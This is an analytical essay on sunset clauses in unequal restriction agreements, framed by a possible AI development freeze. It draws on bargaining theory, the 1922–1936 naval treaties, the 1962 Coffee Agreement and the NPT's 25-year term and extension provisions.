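# Sunset clauses and time-limited restrictions: the NPT, the Iran nuclear deal and a possible AI freeze

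## What an end date does to an unequal agreement

A sunset clause ends a restriction, or a whole agreement, on a date fixed in advance. In April 2026 the United States asked Iran to stop enriching uranium for 20 years, according to Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say* (2026). Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, to low levels for reactor fuel and high levels for weapons. Iran offered a far shorter halt, which NDTV's *US Wanted 20-Year Freeze On Iran's Nuke Dreams* put at up to five years. Washington was not asking for a permanent ban, as Deccan Herald's *Delving into Islamabad talks* (2026) reported, so much of the dispute over enrichment was about how long the halt would last.

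Governments have put end dates on limits on battleships, missiles and coffee exports, and some proposals for an international halt to AI development include one too. The date matters most when the agreement is an unequal restriction, one that binds some parties more tightly than others or preserves a lead one party already has. An end date may make the agreement bearable for the restricted state, the party under the tighter limit, but it may also be the agreement's weakest point for the parties that wanted the limit.

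### Four ways out of a restriction

Under a sunset clause, a limit lapses on a set date without anyone having to act. A state that then does what the treaty used to forbid has broken no promise. Negotiators can set one date for all the limits or a series of dates for different limits.

An extension decision is a vote or agreement, under a procedure set out in the treaty, on whether limits continue after their first term. If extension needs unanimity, a single restricted state can end the limits by refusing, but if a majority is enough, the states that want to keep the limits can outvote it.

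A withdrawal clause lets one party leave early after giving notice. The political scientist Koremenos found in *The Continent of International Law* (2016) that the average international agreement contains one. Where a treaty has no clause on ending or leaving it, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets a presumption against any right to leave. Some treaties with a withdrawal clause also set a period before any party can invoke it. In a 2017 talk at UC Santa Barbara, Koremenos suggested that the delays in the Paris Agreement on climate change might outlast one American president's time in office.

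A relaxation condition is a test that the restricted state must pass before a limit loosens, used instead of a fixed date. For example, inspectors might have to certify some fact, however many years that takes.

In practice, these clauses differ in who loses from a deadlock. If the parties cannot agree on anything before a sunset date, the restriction ends, whereas a limit with a relaxation condition stays in place until they agree that the condition has been met. A state that withdraws must give notice publicly and answer for its decision, but a state that waits for an expiry date does not have to explain itself.

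An end date can matter even to a restricted state that has the right to withdraw, partly because an agreement anyone can quit at will is fragile. Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, modelled the extreme case, in which any party can leave at any moment and the terms favour one of them, though nobody knows at the start which one. In their model, a party stays while it is hopeful and leaves once experience has convinced it that the terms favour someone else. A fixed term with a demanding withdrawal clause keeps a disappointed party in for longer, but that party also knows when the unfavourable terms will end.

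### Why ten years can be acceptable and for ever not

Suppose a strong power asks a weaker one to stop building missiles. If the weaker state agrees permanently, it will always depend on the strong power's restraint, which a signed agreement cannot guarantee. This is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise today not to use the greater power it will have later. The usual remedy for broken promises between states is retaliation in kind. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, explained that this remedy can fail when a deal shifts bargaining power, because the side that has lost ground may no longer be able to retaliate effectively.

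An end date limits how long a state must bear a restriction, so the other side can offer a good deal less compensation, perhaps in trade or relief from sanctions, than it would for a permanent one. If the restriction imposes a burden of 1 unit a year, and the state counts each year at 0.9 of the year before, a permanent limit amounts to a burden of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 units in present terms, and a ten-year limit to about 6.5. For a more patient government, which counts each year at 0.95 of the one before, the figures are 20 and about 8. A government may also want an end date because it can tell its public that an inferior status is temporary, and because it keeps the option of arming later against a neighbour whose intentions it cannot yet judge.

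The other states have to consider the eleventh year, when the restricted state may be richer, partly because of the compensation, and its engineers may have spent a decade on whatever work the agreement left legal. Pre-expiry build-up means preparing, while limits are in force, to exceed them once they lapse. A state can do this without cheating, by training specialists, finishing designs and building factories that stand idle until the limits expire. It may well promise to show restraint afterwards, but the commitment problem then applies to its promises as well as to those of the other states. A power that expects to be relatively weaker in year eleven has a reason to reopen the agreement, or do something worse, in year nine.

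It is unclear how often such fears prevent agreements. Fearon argued that they can do so only if states cannot promise not to exploit their gains and cannot divide those gains in a way that preserves the current balance of power. He examined trade disputes that other scholars had cited as examples and found little evidence that leaders feared later military threats or extortion. Mostly, they seemed to want a larger share of the gains. Such fears are more likely to arise over arms limits, because the weapons being limited are themselves a means of coercion.

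### A long horizon helps enforcement and hardens bargaining

Fearon argued that a long future makes it harder for states to agree on terms, which they must do before they can have an agreement to keep. Earlier theorists of cooperation had mostly thought a long future helped, because states that expect to deal with each other for decades have more to lose from cheating. They called this effect the shadow of the future.

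His model has two phases. In the first, two states each hold out for the version of the deal they prefer, paying the costs of having no agreement, until one gives in. In the second they live under the chosen version, and each can gain for a while by cheating before the other notices. Once it notices, cooperation ends for good. Let *z* be a state's yearly benefit from the agreement (the two benefits add up to 1), *a* the yearly gain from undetected cheating, *c* the yearly cost when both cheat, and *r* the rate at which the state discounts the future. The state will comply as long as

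*r* × (time needed to detect and answer a breach) ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*)/(*a* − *z*)].

The condition has to hold for both states, so the agreement survives only if it holds for the one with the smaller *z*. With *a* = 2, *c* = 1 and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, an agreement with an even split can survive a lag of up to 6.9 years in answering a breach. If one state gets only 0.2, the longest lag it can survive is 5.1 years. These figures are artificial, but it is true in general that unequal agreements between states of equal power need better monitoring. Fearon added that a weak state, which would do very badly without an agreement, will accept more inequality than a strong one.

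Patience does the opposite kind of work in the bargaining phase. If the two versions on offer give a state *x* or *y*, with *x* the better, the average time to agreement is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]),

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two states' costs of going without a deal. In Fearon's own illustration the winner takes everything (*x* = 1, *y* = 0), each state loses 5 a year while they argue, and the discount rate is 10 percent. The average wait is one year. Halve the discount rate, so that both states care more about the future, and the wait doubles. A better deal that will last for decades is worth a long argument, and patient states mind the argument less.

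Fearon read the early Cold War this way. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up that bargaining power for little in return. Taking a long view, it made sense to pay for an arms race and wait for better terms.

The same logic applies to agreements with a limited life. In the model, states settle sooner on average when the gains from cooperation run out sooner. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tests this on a random sample of agreements and reports that negotiations took twice as long when the agreement had no finite term and was not otherwise short-lived. This fits the theory, but governments do not choose terms at random, and they may give short ones to matters that were easy to settle anyway.

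The theory also has a weakness, which Fearon acknowledged. It assumes that only two versions of the deal are available. In models where states know each other's position and can make any offer, they typically agree at once, however patient they are. When each is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, long standoffs become possible again, though they are not inevitable in every model. Such uncertainty is normal between rivals, so the result probably applies to arms talks, but at most as a tendency.

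### Finite terms as a way to learn

States often do not know, when they sign an agreement, who will benefit from it. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, modelled parties that learn how the gains are divided only by living under the agreement for some time. A limited term followed by renegotiation lets them correct a division that has turned out badly for one of them, and the more uncertain the division, the more they want such a term. If results vary widely for reasons unrelated to the agreement, the parties learn little from a trial period and have less reason to go to the trouble of renegotiating. Her case study was the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. In her account, its parties faced this kind of uncertainty and chose this solution.

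*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) tested statistically when states choose finite terms, using a random sample of agreements. Finite terms were more likely where uncertainty was greater and where the states were more averse to risk, and less likely where such terms were burdensome.

Koremenos later assembled a data set of 234 agreements, drawn at random from the treaties that states register with the United Nations. They date from 1925 to 2004 and cover economics, the environment, human rights and security (Koremenos 2019, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*). Most have a finite term, including just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of the economic ones. About 60 percent of the whole sample faced high uncertainty, meaning that shocks could substantially change who gained, or that there was great doubt about how the agreement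 would work in practice. One set of coders judged the uncertainty and another recorded the clauses, so that judgements about uncertainty could not bias the record of the clauses.

Parties to a finite agreement in these data may have kept cooperating after its term ended. Koremenos's working paper *The Continent of International Law* (2009), a forerunner of the book, explains that an extended agreement counts once, while a renegotiated one counts as a new agreement. A long partnership can therefore appear as several short treaties.

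Koremenos's best example is an unequal restriction on coffee exports. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement gave each exporting country a quota, to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance. Many African producers, whose capacity was growing fast, did not want to freeze the market while they were still small. Koremenos argues that the dispute would have been intractable without an end date. With one, every exporter could accept the quotas for a few years, knowing that the next round would reflect the market at that time. The states revised the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share of the total quota fell from 39.2 percent in the first agreement to 30.8 percent in the 1983 one. She concludes that a finite term can make a commitment more credible, because each state has an interest in keeping it for as long as it lasts.

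This is good evidence that an end date can win over a rising state, but it does not settle whether the same is true for weapons. The sample contains only agreements that states reached, so it is not evidence of which ones would have failed without a date. Also, a coffee exporter that loses out when a term ends has lost income, some of which it may win back in the next round, whereas a state that is behind in armaments at that point may not get a next round on tolerable terms.

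### A game with a last round

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why game theorists distrust a known end date. Two states share a limit, and every year each decides whether to comply or cheat. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff for the year, and the second is state B's.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any single year, a state does better by cheating, whatever the other side does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side cheats. Yet each state gets only 1 if both cheat, but 3 if both comply.

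If the game has no known end, the threat of retaliation can keep the states compliant. Suppose each state complies until it sees a breach, then cheats in every later year. The discount factor δ is the weight a state gives next year relative to this one. Steady compliance is worth 3/(1 − δ). A breach brings 5 once and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good as a breach when δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

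An uneven agreement changes these figures. Suppose mutual compliance brings the favoured state 4 and the restricted state 2. The favoured state then needs a discount factor of only 0.25 to keep complying, while the restricted state needs 0.75. This illustrates Fearon's point about asymmetric deals, that the state with the worse terms is more likely to break them.

Now suppose both states know that year ten is the last. Both cheat that year because they have no future cooperation to protect. Each can foresee this in year nine, and complying then would not make the other comply in year ten, so both cheat in year nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to year one. Each state collects 10 units over the decade, before discounting, when it could have had 30.

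Many treaties with an end date still last their full term, and many lead to another treaty. The hope of renewal probably explains much of this. In a model with ten-year terms and a discount factor of 0.9, suppose that a state that complies to the end has some chance of a further term, with the same chance at each later expiry, while a breach rules out renewal. In the even deal, a state does better to comply in year ten if it puts the chance of renewal above about 16 percent. For the restricted state in the uneven deal, the threshold is about 43 percent, though better terms in the next agreement would lower it. But if a restricted state wants the restrictions to end and does not want another term, the prospect of renewal gives it no reason to comply.

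Concern for reputation also discourages cheating, because a government that breaks one agreement in its last year still has to negotiate others, sometimes with the same partners. Uncertainty about the other state helps too. If there is even a modest chance that it will keep complying as long as its partner does, cheating early risks losing years of mutual compliance. Fearon gave little weight to the last-round effect for a related reason. Small changes to the game make the effect disappear, such as when players do not share knowledge of the final date. His example fits a sunset clause badly, since everyone can read the date in the text, although they cannot know whether it will change.

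The speed of the response also matters. In the ten-year game, a state that cheats benefits for a full year before anyone can react. If inspectors catch a breach within weeks, the cheating state gains less, and others may respond with sanctions or force, neither of which expires with the treaty. States seem to take monitoring more seriously in arms limitation than elsewhere in security. Koremenos found that 63 percent of disarmament agreements give an intergovernmental organisation a formal role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

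However, if both states think the limits will be renewed, they expect to be bound by the terms for a long time, so they have nearly as much reason to fight over them as if there were no end date. The date speeds up bargaining only to the extent that both states believe the limits will end then. But the more firmly they believe this, the less the prospect of renewal restrains them in the final years.

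The game also leaves out legal preparation for the end date. Its players can only comply or cheat, and the threat of punishment deters cheating. A state that spends year nine drawing up designs and building factories it doesn't yet run has complied, so the other side has no breach to punish.

### Two predictions

An end date may make restricted states more willing to accept a limit. If so, we would expect them to refuse a permanent limit but accept a dated one, reach agreement sooner than they otherwise would, comply until the limit expires, and be willing to discuss another term. The rival prediction is that an end date leads restricted states to build up their capability in time for expiry. In that case, we would expect spending on permitted preparation to climb as expiry approaches, capability to jump soon afterwards, and the states that wanted the limit to try to move the date or abandon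 the agreement before it expires.

Both can be true of the same treaty. An end date that persuades a government to sign a ten-year agreement may also give its engineers a timetable for building once the agreement expires. A burst of building after expiry does not prove that the end date caused it, because the same state might have built as much, and sooner, without an agreement.

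## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936: an unequal cap that ran out

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a battle fleet three-fifths the size of the American or the British one. Japan ended the treaty in December 1936, the earliest date its terms allowed. Within a year, all three countries had begun building new battleships. This is an imperfect example of a pre-expiry build-up, because the treaty's end date did not work like an ordinary sunset clause and Japanese politics changed a great deal while the treaty was in force.

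### The bargain of 1922

After the First World War the three largest navies were entering a building race. Japan's parliament had voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and the US Congress had approved the biggest naval programme in the country's history. In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the navies stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), scrap a list of existing ones and hold their fleets to a fixed ratio.

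Five powers signed a treaty along these lines the following February. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these ceilings on total tonnage:

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
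| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

That gave Britain, the United States and Japan a ratio of 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The parties also agreed to a building holiday, under which none would start a capital ship before 12 November 1931. The exceptions were two British battleships, some French and Italian replacements, and ships to replace any lost by accident.

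Japan's navy had held since 1907 that it needed 70 percent of American strength. The gap between 60 and 70 percent was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. Tomosaburo Kato, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, accepted the lower figure in return for a freeze on Pacific bases. Under Article XIX, the United States could not add fortifications or enlarge naval facilities in the Philippines or Guam. Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong, and Japan for Formosa (now Taiwan), the Kuriles and several other island groups. The freeze did not cover Hawaii or Singapore. An American fleet crossing the Pacific to fight Japan would therefore arrive without a strong base for repairs and supplies, which partly made up for Japan's shortfall in ships. Japan also kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had wanted to scrap.

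More broadly, Kato agreed because he wanted to stop a risky naval competition and believed that Japan's security depended above all on avoiding war with the United States, as the historian Sadao Asada explained in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994).

### Article XXIII

The treaty was to stay in force until at least 31 December 1936. A party could end it on that date by giving the US government two years' written notice, by 31 December 1934. If none did, the treaty continued with no fixed end, and any party could end it later with two years' notice. Notice from one party ended the treaty for all five, which then had to meet in conference within a year.

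The limits therefore stayed in force unless a party gave notice, unlike limits under a true sunset clause, which expire by default. A party that missed the December 1934 date could still give notice, and a month's delay would have extended the treaty by only a month. In effect, Article XXIII combined a guaranteed minimum term with a withdrawal clause under which one party's exit ended the treaty for all.

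The parties could also adjust the terms before then. Any of them could call a conference if a change of circumstances affected its naval security, and the United States had to convene one after eight years to consider advances in technology. All the parties had to agree to any change.

### The split in the Japanese navy

Tomosaburo Kato's fiercest opponent was Vice-Admiral Kanji Kato (no relation), the chief naval expert on his own delegation. Kanji Kato believed that a sovereign nation had a right to parity, so even 70 percent was a concession, and he regarded the ratio as an unequal treaty dictated by the Americans. On the day Japan accepted it, he wept and shouted that war with America had begun.

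The older Kato overruled him but died in August 1923. By then the Naval General Staff, where Kanji Kato was vice-chief, had helped to rewrite the national defence policy, which now treated a clash with the United States as inevitable. Cuts to the service added to the discontent. The Naval Academy's 1922 intake was less than a fifth of the previous year's. Officers tried to make up for having fewer ships by training harder, and in August 1927 four cruisers collided during a night exercise, with 120 casualties. Kanji Kato, by then commanding the Combined Fleet, told his officers that they needed more such drills.

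The moderates still had a good argument. In 1928 a navy committee under Vice-Admiral Kichisaburo Nomura concluded that the treaty on the whole favored Japan, because it limited two industrial powers that could outbuild Japan. The committee still insisted on 70 percent for smaller warships, Asada noted, but it preferred a fixed inferiority in battleships to an open building race.

The treaty was better for Japan than the ratio alone would indicate, because the United States neglected its navy. At the end of 1933, the naval treaties allowed the United States 1,186,000 tons of warships of all the limited types. The U.S. Naval Institute (1966) counts 1,038,660 tons in the American fleet at that time, but only 708,550 tons were still within the treaties' age limits, about 60 percent of the total allowed. Kanji Kato himself pointed out around 1930 that Japan already had 74 percent of American strength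 in smaller warships and over 80 percent in heavy cruisers.

### What the London treaty changed

The 1922 treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. According to MacDonald (1962), Britain had refused to restrict these types because France wanted 90,000 tons of submarines. Navies then built cruisers to the maximum permitted size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to cap them, mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree, and the powers tried again in London in 1930.

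Japan asked for 70 percent of American tonnage in smaller warships overall, 70 percent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. It got almost exactly 70 percent overall, parity in submarines at 52,700 tons, and only about 60 percent in heavy cruisers. To make the heavy cruiser ratio easier for Japan to accept, the United States agreed to finish its last heavy cruisers late. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2010, put Japan's heavy cruiser share at 72.2 percent in 1935, falling towards 60 percent by 1938. The harsher ratio would therefore take full effect only after the treaty had expired, which gave Japan a reason to make sure it did expire.

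The London treaty extended the building holiday for battleships through 1936 (Article 1, in NavWeaps' text of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Unlike the Washington treaty, it contained a true sunset clause. Article 23 ended most of its provisions on 31 December 1936 without any party having to give notice, and required the parties to meet in 1935 to frame a replacement (copy held by the National Library of New Zealand). Both treaties could now end on the same date, but if nobody acted, the London treaty's building holiday and limits on smaller warships would lapse, while the Washington treaty's caps on battleships and freeze on Pacific bases would continue.

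In Tokyo the terms caused a constitutional crisis. Kanji Kato, now chief of the Naval General Staff, opposed them, and his allies argued that the government had usurped the Emperor's supreme command by overriding Kato. In July 1930 the Supreme Military Council formally told the Emperor that the navy opposed continuing the treaty beyond 1936. The government won, and Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October, as the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* recounts. The end date probably made ratification easier for the navy to tolerate, but it also became the treaty's opponents' deadline for ending it.

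They soon had little opposition. Weeks after ratification, a gunman shot the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, who later died of his wounds. Mineo Osumi, who became navy minister in 1933, forced out senior officers who had supported the treaties.

### Japan's notice

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the Washington treaty in 1936. Its ambassador, Hiroshi Saito, explained why in a statement that the State Department filed as *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or sharply limit "aggressive war vessels". It had invited the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. Saito denied that Japan intended to expand its navy and promised to seek a fairer treaty.

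The Americans regretted the decision but could not call it a breach. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Secretary of State Cordell Hull acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. An American telegram in the files of the Office of the Historian advised against blaming Japan for something it had a legal right to do. According to the telegram, Japan had acted illegally by violating a separate 1922 treaty on China.

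The conference that Article XXIII required opened in London in December 1935. Japan demanded the same upper limit for all three leading navies. Britain and the United States refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936.

### Who was preparing for 1937

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 March 1934 | Roosevelt signs the Vinson–Trammell Act |
| August 1934 | Japan's Naval General Staff takes the decision behind the *Yamato* class |
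| 29 December 1934 | Japan gives notice |
| October 1935 | Japanese designers settle *Yamato*'s main features |
| 31 December 1936 | The Washington treaty and most of the London treaty end |
| 1 January 1937 | Britain lays down *King George V* and *Prince of Wales* |
| March 1937 | *Yamato*'s design is ready |
| 27 October 1937 | The United States lays down *North Carolina* |
| 4 November 1937 | Japan lays down *Yamato* |

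*Yamato* is the clearest case of preparation while the limits were in force. *Les cuirassés de la classe "Yamato"* (Navires et Histoire des Marines du Monde) dates the staff decision to August 1934, four months before the notice. Over the next year or so, designers considered 24 versions of between 49,000 and 68,000 tons, according to Navypedia, all far above the 35,000-ton limit. They expected the United States to keep its new battleships small enough for the locks of the Panama Canal, so Japan could hope to make up for having fewer ships by building bigger ones. None of this broke the treaty, which restricted building and acquiring ships but not designing them.

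Even so, the end date was not a simple cause of *Yamato*. The 35,000-ton limit would have stayed in force if Japan had not given notice to end it. Japan's navy wanted the treaty gone so that it could escape the ratio, and it wanted the giant ship for much the same reason. Before the 1922 treaty, Japan had already planned four 47,500-ton battleships with 18-inch guns, the calibre that *Yamato* eventually carried. The early start also gave Japan no lead in construction, since it laid down *Yamato* ten months after the limits lapsed and a few days after the Americans began *North Carolina*.

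The Vinson–Trammell Act was less a preparation for the treaties' expiry than it looks. Roosevelt (1934), in *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill*, stressed that Congress had approved building up to treaty strength "and not beyond". Most of the work would replace old ships. The Senate had earlier passed a bill with a similar aim, which the House never took up, and in 1933 Roosevelt put $238 million of relief money into the navy to create jobs, as the U.S. Senate's *78th Congress Senate Document* records. These measures would have made sense even if the treaties had had no expiry date. They also left the United States better placed if Japan left the treaties, a possibility that Japan's conduct since its 1931 invasion of Manchuria gave Washington reason to consider.

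Britain was one of the states that wanted to keep the limits, but it was also the first to lay down battleships after they lapsed. It began two on the first day after the building holiday ended, so it must have finished much of the planning while the holiday was in force. Most of its battleships dated from the First World War, so it needed new ones anyway, and the Washington treaty itself let navies replace capital ships after twenty years. A long building holiday makes whole fleets grow old together, so some burst of construction was likely even if nobody wanted a race. Both British ships also kept to the 35,000-ton limit on individual ships, which Britain, the United States and France had retained in a new treaty signed in March 1936. That treaty dropped the ratios and was due to run until the end of 1942.

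By the mid-1930s, Japan's expansion in China was pushing up naval spending, and governments had come to see shipbuilding as a way out of the Depression. The end of the treaties explains when governments began the new battleships and why *Yamato* could be so large, but it does much less to explain why they wanted to build.

### Restraint, or a race postponed

Between February 1922 and the end of 1936, the three largest navies laid down only two battleships, both British and both allowed by the treaty. The navies also scrapped ships as promised and cut their budgets. The battleship limits held until their final day, even though a known end date creates a temptation to cheat early. Dingman reported that some Japanese historians later argued the limits had served Japan well, since it prospered and gained relative strength while they lasted.

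Critics reply that the competition only moved to other kinds of ships. In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, Ernest May recalled the political scientist Hedley Bull's view that limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on aircraft carriers and submarines. Japan built large submarines and planned to use them, along with heavy cruisers, to wear down an American fleet as it crossed the Pacific. American officers, denied forward bases, worked on carriers and submarines with longer range. Some of this would have happened anyway as aircraft improved, and the London treaty capped smaller warships for six years. But the limits on battleships clearly affected where navies put their money and ingenuity.

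Critics also say the treaties left Britain and the United States too weak to deter Japan. The American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison blamed them for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. This criticism seems only partly right, because for most of the period the United States did not build even the fleet the treaties allowed, and Congress would probably not have paid for large Pacific bases even without Article XIX.

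Japanese resentment of the ratio outlasted the moderates who had defended the bargain. An open race might well have left Japan with less than 60 percent of American strength, but no Japanese government would have had to agree to that in a treaty. When Japan finally had the chance to renegotiate, it asked for parity rather than the 70 percent that its navy had sought since 1907.

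## Why the NPT was given a 25-year term

Under the Washington treaty, the limits ended for all five navies when one country gave notice. The United States and the Soviet Union, which drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in the 1960s, wanted to avoid this, and their early drafts had no end date. Several governments refused to commit themselves forever. As a compromise, the treaty called for a conference 25 years after it took effect, where a majority of the parties would decide how much longer it would last.

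The NPT deliberately restricts some states more than others. It lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their nuclear weapons. Every other party promises not to make or acquire them, and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that it is not diverting civil nuclear material to weapons. In return it gets help with civil nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Bunn (1994), who had helped to negotiate the treaty for the United States, described a compromise in which the nuclear powers kept their weapons "for the time being". The non-nuclear states also gained from each other's promises, since a government could give up the bomb expecting its neighbours to do the same.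 American experts thought in the mid-1960s that more than ten further countries could acquire nuclear weapons within a decade.

### From no end date to 25 years

A committee of eighteen nations, co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union, negotiated the treaty in Geneva. Thomas Graham's *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* (1989) traces the drafts. An American draft of August 1965 would have kept the treaty in force indefinitely, and a Soviet draft the next month gave it "unlimited duration". Both let a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 also had a withdrawal clause and no end date. In August 1967 the co-chairmen submitted identical drafts, again with unlimited duration.

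An American background paper from February 1967, quoted in Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*, predicted that non-nuclear countries would probably resist a treaty of unlimited duration that set no date for the nuclear powers to halt the arms race. American officials hoped that a review conference after five years would satisfy these countries.

One objection to a permanent treaty was that nuclear technology was changing too fast for anyone to judge such a commitment. Günther Diehl, head of planning at the West German foreign ministry, told an American official in January 1967 that the treaty might make it harder for German industry to keep up. Roberto Caracciolo, Italy's representative in Geneva, warned against imprisoning future generations in "an iron corset" that could not adjust to changing conditions and might burst. The Japanese nuclear industry worried that inspectors would make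 it shut down plants to verify the fuel in them.

Switzerland added a political objection in a memorandum to the committee, arguing that non-nuclear states could not bind themselves indefinitely if the nuclear powers failed to limit their own arms. It wanted a definite period, followed by a conference to decide on renewal, and pointed out that the nuclear powers could use that period to adopt such limits.

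West Germany and Italy also relied on American nuclear weapons instead of having their own. Their alliance with the United States was not unlimited, Bunn noted, so they did not want to renounce the bomb without limit. Many other governments were anxious about protection too. Speakers raised security guarantees in 62 percent of the speeches in a 1968 UN debate on the treaty, according to a count Koremenos cites in an article reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007). Disarmament could make this problem worse for America's allies, because a smaller American arsenal might protect them less well. Italy also feared that European unification would become impossible if the treaty endorsed Britain and France as nuclear powers and left Germany and Italy permanently without the bomb.

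In October 1967 Italy proposed that the treaty last for a fixed number of years, not yet specified, and then renew itself for terms of the same length. A government could leave at the end of any term by giving six months' notice, without giving a reason, and the treaty would continue for the others. Supporters of unlimited duration replied that if states knew the treaty would end on a particular date, they would feel pressure to obtain nuclear weapons by then. Italy's plan partly addressed this concern because the treaty as a whole would not expire, but states would still have had to wonder which of their neighbours would leave at the end of each term. The Soviet Union rejected such an easy exit.

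The co-chairmen tabled their compromise on 18 January 1968. They adopted Italy's idea of an initial term that further terms might follow, but replaced individual exits with a collective decision at a conference, much as Switzerland had suggested. They kept the original withdrawal clause. Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who wrote a history of the negotiations, thought the drafters chose 25 years because the nuclear era was barely that old.

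Few of the critics were satisfied with the 25-year term. West Germany preferred five to ten years. Tanzania complained that developing countries would remain in "comparative technological backwardness" for the whole period, and India and Brazil objected that the treaty legitimised the growth of the nuclear powers' arsenals. Italy tried to bring back its exit clause. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, then wrote to the Italian foreign minister that the United States had already accommodated all Italy's demands, and Italy voted for the draft. The three nuclear powers behind the treaty and more than 50 other countries signed it on 1 July 1968, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). It took effect on 5 March 1970, so the conference was due in 1995.

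### One conference and three choices

The compromise is in Article X.2, which required the conference to decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods".

| Choice | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | The treaty has no further end date |
| One fixed period | The treaty ends when the period does |
| Successive fixed periods | On Bunn's reading, each period follows the last automatically unless the parties vote to stop |

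The third choice needs interpretation. Bunn reasoned that two 25-year periods with no decision between them would be the same as one 50-year period, and that lawyers presume drafters do not add useless words. He went back to the negotiations and concluded that the plural "periods" came from Italy's proposal for automatic renewal. On his reading, a later conference could halt the renewals, which he called a form of "group withdrawal". This is a plausible account of what the drafters meant, although the treaty article does not describe how a conference would do this.

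Extending the NPT for a single fixed period would have given it an ordinary sunset clause. The treaty provided for only one extension conference, as Selezneva also observed in *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension*. Bunn thought there was a strong case that a second conference would be illegal, so a two-year extension might end the treaty after two years. He warned that in the meantime some states might plan for nuclear weapons in case their rivals were soon free to build them.

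The decision needed a majority of all the parties, including those that did not attend. With 170 parties, an option needed 86 votes, so each absence made every option harder to pass. The nuclear-weapon states had no veto, so the restricted states would decide how long the restriction lasted, which is unusual for an unequal agreement. Many of them had reason to keep it because it also restricted their neighbours. States in the minority would have to accept the result or use the withdrawal clause.

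Extending the treaty was also far easier than changing it. An amendment needs the support of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's board of governors. Even then, it binds only the states that ratify it. An extension needed no new ratification, because the parties had accepted the extension procedure when they joined.

### Could the treaty lapse in 1995?

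In June 1988 the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, told the UN that the NPT "expires in 1995" and proposed a replacement that would commit the nuclear powers to eliminating their weapons by 2010. India had never joined the NPT, but Nigeria, a member, also raised the treaty's expiry that October, warning that some states might have no incentive to extend it unless the nuclear powers gave them binding assurances against nuclear attack.

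Graham, then general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that the treaty could not simply lapse. Article X.2 let the conference continue the treaty in several ways but not end it at once. The negotiating record supported this reading. Egypt had accepted the paragraph in February 1968 on condition that it could not "in any way make possible" the treaty's termination after 25 years, and the American representative had told the committee that the conference would decide "how much longer the treaty should continue". Graham concluded that if states boycotted the conference or could not agree, the treaty would remain in force until a majority decided otherwise.

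He also argued that the conference could not attach new substantive conditions to an extension, since that would amount to an amendment. It could set an end date by choosing a short fixed period. He thought even one week would be technically possible, though contrary to the spirit of the provision.

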